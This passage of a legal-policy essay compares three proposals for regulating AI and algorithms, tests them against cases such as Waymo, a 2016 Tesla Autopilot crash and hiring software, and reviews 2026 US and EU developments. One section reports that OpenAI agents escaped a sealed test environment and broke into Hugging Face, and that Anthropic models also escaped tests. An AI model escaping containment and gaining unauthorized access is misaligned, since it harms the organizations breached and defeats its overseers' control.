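The larger problem for Tutt is that Waymo collected this evidence by driving hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, which his agency would have forbidden until it approved the cars. Some evidence is available earlier. After its first million miles without a driver, Waymo (2023) also cited reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well its software avoided collisions. Such tests are worth requiring, but they cover only situations that somebody thought to include, and Tutt worried mainly about errors that nobody would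 predict.

Approval in stages would be more practical. The agency could allow a small fleet on a few streets based on simulations and supervised driving, then expand the permission as results came in. The power to approve with conditions, which Tutt proposed, would allow this. His limit of 80 injuries per 100 million miles would also help, since 3.75 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet meets it. The fatality standard, which Tutt proposed for granting approval, would then be useful for deciding whether a company keeps it.

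Frequent harms are much easier to test for in advance. Under Tutt's standard for hiring software, the pool of favored applicants must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. A company could test this on old applications before the software had rejected anyone.

### Critics of the comparison with drugs

Powerful people have adopted the phrase "FDA for AI" since 2017. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable systems. In May 2026, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett suggested releasing new models only after they are proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval in October, according to Shibu's *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

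The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls the idea "a blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether to create an agency. AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, found that the FDA's methods fit finished applications best, because a reviewer can ask whether a product works for a stated purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, and nobody can list all its possible harms in advance.

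Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) explains that a drug is a compound with a known formula, while a model's behavior changes when somebody trains it further, words a request differently or connects it to other systems. The article notes one exception. Whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw is a fairly objective question, so something like a toxicity test is possible for that danger.

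The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that the FDA's premarket review is insufficient for AI medical devices, because many of them become unpredictable only once they are in use. Tutt wrote little about what his agency would do after approval. AI Now found that the FDA becomes much less effective once a product is on sale, which is one reason AI Now considers premarket approval potentially the most powerful point to intervene.

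*Certified Safe* proposes oversight that would start earlier than Tutt's. Its plan copies the way the FAA certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training any model above a large threshold of computing power, and the regulator would agree on the safety requirements during training. Oversight would start this early because a rule triggered by sale, like Tutt's, misses models that are stolen or that the developer uses only internally.

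Tutt answers the objection about delay least well. Thierer and Chilson warn that updates are so frequent that an assessment could be out of date before it was finished. Tutt replied to the broader complaint that regulation holds back innovation, arguing that some regulation is inevitable and that a single expert agency would be quicker than a patchwork. He may be right about the patchwork, but he proposed no procedure for updates, whereas Scherer at least proposed a shortened review for new versions.

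Thierer and Chilson expect established companies to capture the agency by helping to write the first rules and using them against newer rivals. Tutt admitted that concentrated power carries this risk, but judged that the alternative was more likely to be "incoherence and inaction". He also thought that two agencies with overlapping powers would be harder to capture than one, which is difficult to reconcile with his wish to give the new agency the final word. The FDA's funding is another reason to worry about capture. AI Now cites an estimate that fees from the companies the FDA reviews pay for 65% of its work, and the FDA negotiates with the industry over how to spend them. An algorithm agency could avoid this if Congress funded it from taxes.

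### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Tutt wanted to insulate the agency from politics. He modeled it on the CFPB, whose single director could be removed by the president only "for cause", meaning misconduct or neglect, not a policy disagreement. A federal appeals court had ruled that arrangement unconstitutional in 2016, so Tutt suggested as a fallback a commission like the FTC, whose several members had similar protection.

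Neither is available any longer. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* that Congress cannot protect the head of a single-director agency in this way, as Axios' *The Supreme Court case that could hand Trump unchecked power* recalls. On June 29, 2026, the court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court struck down the protection of FTC commissioners and overruled the 1935 precedent behind it.

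The Supreme Court's ruling applies to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to the law firm Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. Chief Justice Roberts gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices without such power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Tutt's agency would write rules, prosecute violations and keep products off the market, so the ruling would almost certainly apply to its head. A president could then dismiss that person for refusing to approve a favored company's model.

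Independence matters less for premarket approval than it might seem. As AI Now notes, the FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, an ordinary executive department. It never had the independence Tutt wanted for his agency, but its reviewers still withheld approval of thalidomide.

Political control is still a danger, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review of frontier models and expressly authorized no mandatory licensing. The White House then used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company had to shut them down. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) objected that nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. He dislikes FDA-style approval but thought a process set by Congress would be better than this,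 because officials would have to publish their reasons and companies could appeal. Those protections would apply no matter who could fire the agency's head.

A broad mandate has also been riskier since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Tutt wanted Congress to give his agency a general duty to keep "unacceptably dangerous" algorithms off the market and let its experts work out the details. A developer could now ask a judge to decide what that phrase covers without deferring to the agency. AI Now advises Congress to state expressly that a new agency may settle such questions itself, but a court could still hold that Congress had delegated too much of its lawmaking power.

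## How the three differ on compulsion, scope and timing

Calo's commission would give a company that wants to sell a new machine advice it could ignore, Scherer's agency would let the company choose between two liability rules, and Tutt's agency could ban the machine.

| | Calo (2014) | Scherer (2016) | Tutt (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Robots, plus software that acts on the world "directly" | AI, as the agency defines it and the legislature ratifies | Algorithms, with approval only for the complex and dangerous |
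| What the agency may do | Advise, convene, fund research | Set standards, test, certify | Set standards, require disclosure, approve or refuse |
| An unapproved product | Goes on sale as usual, since no approval exists | Goes on sale under strict, joint and several liability | Stays off the market, with penalties for selling it |
| Who decides on safety | Existing agencies, legislatures and courts | The agency if the developer applies, otherwise the developer | The agency, with the burden of proof on the company |

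### One crash under three regimes

In May 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, hit a tractor-trailer that was turning left across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla was not sure of the cause, and Tutt listed the explanations in circulation. The radar and camera may have missed the trailer. The software may have failed to distinguish its white side from a bright sky, or mistaken it for an overhead sign. Or the system may have detected the danger but been unable to stop the car in time.

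Calo's commission would not have changed how the car went on sale. American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the highway safety agency can order a recall if it finds a defect. After the crash, that agency could have asked the commission's engineers to examine the car's software, as it had asked NASA to examine Toyota's. How strict this regime is depends on the agency the commission advises. Tutt cited reports from September 2016 that the highway safety agency might ask Congress, for the first time, for power to approve technology before it went on the road. If Congress had agreed, Calo's advisers would have been helping to run a system close to Tutt's.

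Scherer's statute would have let Tesla choose whether to have Autopilot certified. If Tesla had sold it without a certificate, the driver's family could have recovered full damages from either Tesla or the camera supplier without proving which explanation was right. With a certificate, the family would have had to prove negligence, and the explanations point to different mistakes by different companies, or perhaps to nobody's mistake if the car could not have stopped in time.

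Scherer's proposal exempted tests from strict liability only in closed environments, so Tesla would also have had to rely on simulations or accept strict liability for tests on public roads. This seems fair to pedestrians, but it would make the evidence most useful for certification the most expensive to collect.

Tutt's agency would have kept Autopilot off the road until Tesla proved it safe, which would have involved the difficulties of counting miles described above. It might well have approved the software for highways only, as in Tutt's cruise-control example. That condition would not have prevented this crash, which happened on a highway where trucks could turn across the traffic. To prevent it, the agency would have had to limit approval to highways without such crossings and require the software to enforce that limit. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2017 that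 Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads the company had not designed it for.

### Shavell's test for liability and regulation

The economist Steven Shavell's 1984 paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* explains when each approach controls risk better. A company usually knows more than a regulator about its product's risks and the cost of extra care, which favors liability because the company can weigh likely damages against the cost of precautions. Liability also usually costs less to administer, since courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect safe and unsafe products alike. But regulation works better when the company could not pay for the harm or its victims are unlikely to sue, because the threat of damages is then too weak.

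Suppose a $1 million test would prevent $5 million of expected harm from a risky system but only $200,000 from a safer one. A regulator that cannot tell the systems apart must require the test for both or for neither. Under strict liability, the risky system's maker runs the test and the safer system's maker skips it, which is the right result. But if victims recover damages for only a tenth of the harm, the test saves the risky system's maker only $500,000, so that maker skips it too.

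Scherer's approach suits driverless taxis fairly well, because a crash leaves a wreck, a police report and an identifiable victim, and the company usually has money and detailed driving data. It is a poor fit for hiring software, since a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision, let alone how it treated everyone else. Few applicants will therefore sue, whereas an agency could act without waiting for a complaint.

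Suing is difficult even for people who know what happened. *How Should AI Liability Work*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes an implicit "liability wall" around software. Most tort law concerns harm in the physical world, and lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care for software developers. Scherer's certificate would expose victims to this difficulty by making them prove negligence, though his agency's published standards might help by giving courts a definition of reasonable care. A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

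Limits on the ability to pay favor Tutt's approach when the possible harm is enormous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It includes a finding that such harm could exceed what any individual victim, deployer or downstream provider could absorb or insure. That is a good reason to hold the developer liable, since it is probably richer. But if the developer could not pay either, Shavell's reasoning supports control in advance.

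It is less clear whether the company or the regulator knows more about an algorithm's risks. IBM's engineers could only guess why Watson answered "Toronto". If the company understands its system little better than the regulator does, liability loses much of its usual advantage, although it still gives the company a reason to investigate. Tutt's burden of proof would make the company investigate before the sale. His agency would have to review only the dangerous minority of algorithms, but if those were updated frequently, its administrative costs could still exceed those of Scherer's voluntary reviews and the resulting lawsuits.

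Shavell thought it was often best to use both regulation and liability. He also warned against letting companies escape liability by complying with regulation, since those with unusually risky products would then do no more than the rules required. AIDA partly conflicts with this warning because it exempts developers from strict liability if the agency has certified them. They remain liable for negligence, so they still have some reason to exceed the agency's standards.

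American lawmakers have not settled on either tort law or licensing. A draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would have Congress declare that tort law is better suited than licensing to rapidly changing AI. But in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) found lawmakers in both the United States and the European Union turning to risk regulation, and thought this unsurprising because AI's risks arguably strain the traditional liability model.

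### Robots, AI or algorithms

Tutt argued that regulation should focus on algorithms rather than robots, as Calo had proposed, because changes in algorithms, not machinery, created the need for new law. He quoted the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who held that the power to injure people physically is not essential to robots but is "particularly salient" to lawyers. Calo replied to a similar argument from Doctorow by stressing embodiment, since courts treat a broken bone differently from a lost document.

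Elsewhere in the Brookings paper, though, Calo showed that a law can work badly when it names a type of machine. State drone laws usually covered only "unmanned aircraft systems", so the police could still use wall-climbing robots, or even birds with cameras strapped to them. A law about robots could fail to cover dangerous software for the same reason.

Scherer avoided choosing a single definition of AI. The leading textbook of the time offered eight, and he noted that people's idea of AI shifts as computers master tasks that once seemed to require intelligence. His agency would therefore review its definition periodically, and the legislature would ratify each change. Courts have since stopped deferring to agencies about unclear laws, so a definition that Congress itself has adopted is now much safer from challenge. But Congress can take years to pass anything, and an outdated definition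 would remain in force in the meantime.

A stock-trading program shows that what triggers a rule can matter as much as the definition. Calo's commission would have advised the SEC about such programs even though they have no bodies. Calo imagined a learning program that combines innocent-looking data with public information and infers what the law would treat as inside information. The traders might escape prosecution because they did not know what the program had inferred.

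Tutt's sample standard would require a company to predict, with 95% confidence, how much a trading program's returns will fluctuate, and to report the prediction to investors. That would help the people whose money the program manages, but it would do little to prevent a flash crash, in which many programs react to one another. Tutt's ban on unapproved sales also might not apply to a fund that writes a program for its own use, because the fund neither distributes nor sells it. Scherer would hold companies strictly liable if they "develop, sell, or operate" uncertified AI, which clearly includes the fund, but he did not say whether this would override the doctrine that limits tort claims for purely financial losses.

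Chatbots, which also have no bodies, resemble one example in Calo's Brookings paper, a Twitter bot created by the comedian Stephen Colbert. The bot combined pieces of film reviews with the names of Fox News personalities, and suggested that one of them had got drunk on communion wine. Public figures who sue for libel must prove "actual malice", which is hard to do when a program generated the sentence. Calo's commission could have advised a court on that problem. Scherer's agency could certify chatbots if its definition of AI included language models.

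Under Tutt's plan the chatbot is clearly an algorithm, but its maker usually keeps the software on its own servers and sells only the answers. Tutt mentioned companies that sell "algorithmic services" when discussing who should be responsible for harm. He did not say whether selling a service counts as distributing the algorithm, though Congress could settle that with one sentence.

A model that stays inside its developer's company is the hardest case, and it has already arisen. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a sealed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then warned that its own models had also escaped tests and gained unauthorized access to other organizations (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a swarm of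 700 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack and stresses that the models in these incidents were unreleased.

Calo's commission would have had no right to enter the laboratory. Tutt wrote in his abstract that companies should not distribute or sell certain algorithms without approval, but he later required approval before "deployment". That wording is broader, so his agency might control a model that already writes its developer's code, but probably not one still being tested, as OpenAI's model was.

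Of the three proposals, Scherer's applies most to AI still being tested in the laboratory, though only after harm has occurred. He would make developers of uncertified AI strictly liable, so Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI without proving negligence. He exempts tests that follow the agency's rules, which makes sense only if closed test environments actually contain the AI. If OpenAI had followed those rules and the agents had escaped anyway, Hugging Face would apparently have had to prove negligence.

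### Too soon or too late

Calo wanted the government to prepare early and leave enforcement for later. He wrote in the Brookings paper that the time to think about the legal infrastructure was "right now". Early decisions to protect online speech and shield websites from liability for their users' posts had helped the internet thrive, and he expected that the government could not be so hands-off with robots. But he thought it was too soon for general enforcement, and Nevada's first law on driverless cars was a good example of rules written too early.

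Tutt answered that algorithms improve exponentially, so "too soon" would turn into "too late" in "the blink of an eye". Driverless cars have not followed this pattern. Nevada passed a law on them in 2011, and fifteen years later Waymo was still expanding in stages, which gave regulators plenty of time to study the results.

General-purpose models support Tutt's argument better. When he published, no company sold anything like today's chatbots. The Institute for Law & AI reports that by September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for slower development. But an agency founded in 2017 would have started with the wrong products, since Tutt's sample standards covered cars, trading programs and hiring software. Its main value by 2026 would have been an experienced staff with the power to demand information. This supports founding an agency early, but it does not show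 that the agency should have started with bans.

Scherer wanted a debate "sooner rather than later". His proposed statute, AIDA, presumptively exempts products already in commercial operation a year before enactment, so it would exempt more products the longer Congress delays. This matters little for frontier models, which companies replace quickly, but it could matter a great deal for software that a factory or hospital keeps for twenty years.

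The legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman doubted that any of these agencies would provide a lasting solution. In *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (2020), she argued that AI's speed, complexity and unpredictability strain the usual methods of administrative law, and that the institutions and incentives behind AI development add to the problem. She saw limits to regulating one industry at a time, but thought a robotics commission or an "FDA for algorithms" would also be of limited use.

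Her objection is strongest against Tutt, whose agency would approve a particular version of an algorithm that keeps changing. Calo's advisers could change their advice every week, but they would do nothing about developers' incentives. Scherer tried to change those incentives, but his agency would still have to keep its standards current. It may be too much to ask that any agency last in its original form, since Congress rewrote the powers of Tutt's model, the FDA, after the elixir deaths and again after thalidomide.

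### The American proposals of 2026

On September 11, 2026, Rozen reported for Reuters that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty on companies to design safe AI products (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The duty would apply to the most advanced models and cover catastrophic risks, according to Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. On September 14, Rozen added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

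The Senate draft's scheme is compulsory but weaker than Tutt's premarket approval. A company could release its model unless the government acted to stop it, whereas Tutt would keep the model off the market until the agency approved it. The difference matters most when too little is known about a product's risks. The FDA's reviewers could hold up thalidomide because the evidence for it was thin, but an official with only a power to block might have had to show that the drug was dangerous.

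The draft's prospects looked poor. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week, but by September 14 they had published no text. President Trump said on September 14 that existing powers were adequate, and on November 19 Smalley still described the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI. The same day, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

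The House already had a bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 with backers including Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan. It would require developers to assess catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Reports of serious incidents would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Trahan's November revision provides for an Office of AI Security.

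These duties resemble the disclosure and outside certification in the middle of Tutt's range of powers, but stop short of approval before sale. Unlike all three lawyers' proposals, the bill bases its scope on how advanced the model is and how large its developer is. That spares most of the industry, but, as with the Illinois audit bill, a small company with a powerful model could face only light requirements.

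The Hugging Face break-in has shifted attention to what happens before release. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for compulsory independent audits and for more scrutiny of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally (ARI, 2026).

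Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would intervene earlier still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Tutt's agency would wait until a product was ready for the market. By then, developers might already have used such a model to help design its successor. Amodei's waiting period would address that directly, but the government would need inspectors inside the company to know when the period had begun.

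### Compulsory checks in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess high-risk systems before putting them on the market or into service. It defines high risk mainly by use, so software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit needs a check, while a program that trades shares generally does not. For most of these uses the company carries out the assessment itself, so the check is compulsory, but officials don't have the power to refuse approval that Tutt wanted them to have. Outside bodies must examine some products, including many medical devices. Cars come mainly under separate European law, which requires official approval before sale, so the rules for driverless cars are closer to Tutt's proposal in Europe than in the United States.

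The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, and these can apply to work inside the laboratory. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European AI Office. It contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

The EU has postponed the high-risk checks, which were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27 moved the start to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Tutt's agency could easily have met the same problem, and it would then have had to either hold back every product that needed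 approval or judge them without settled standards.
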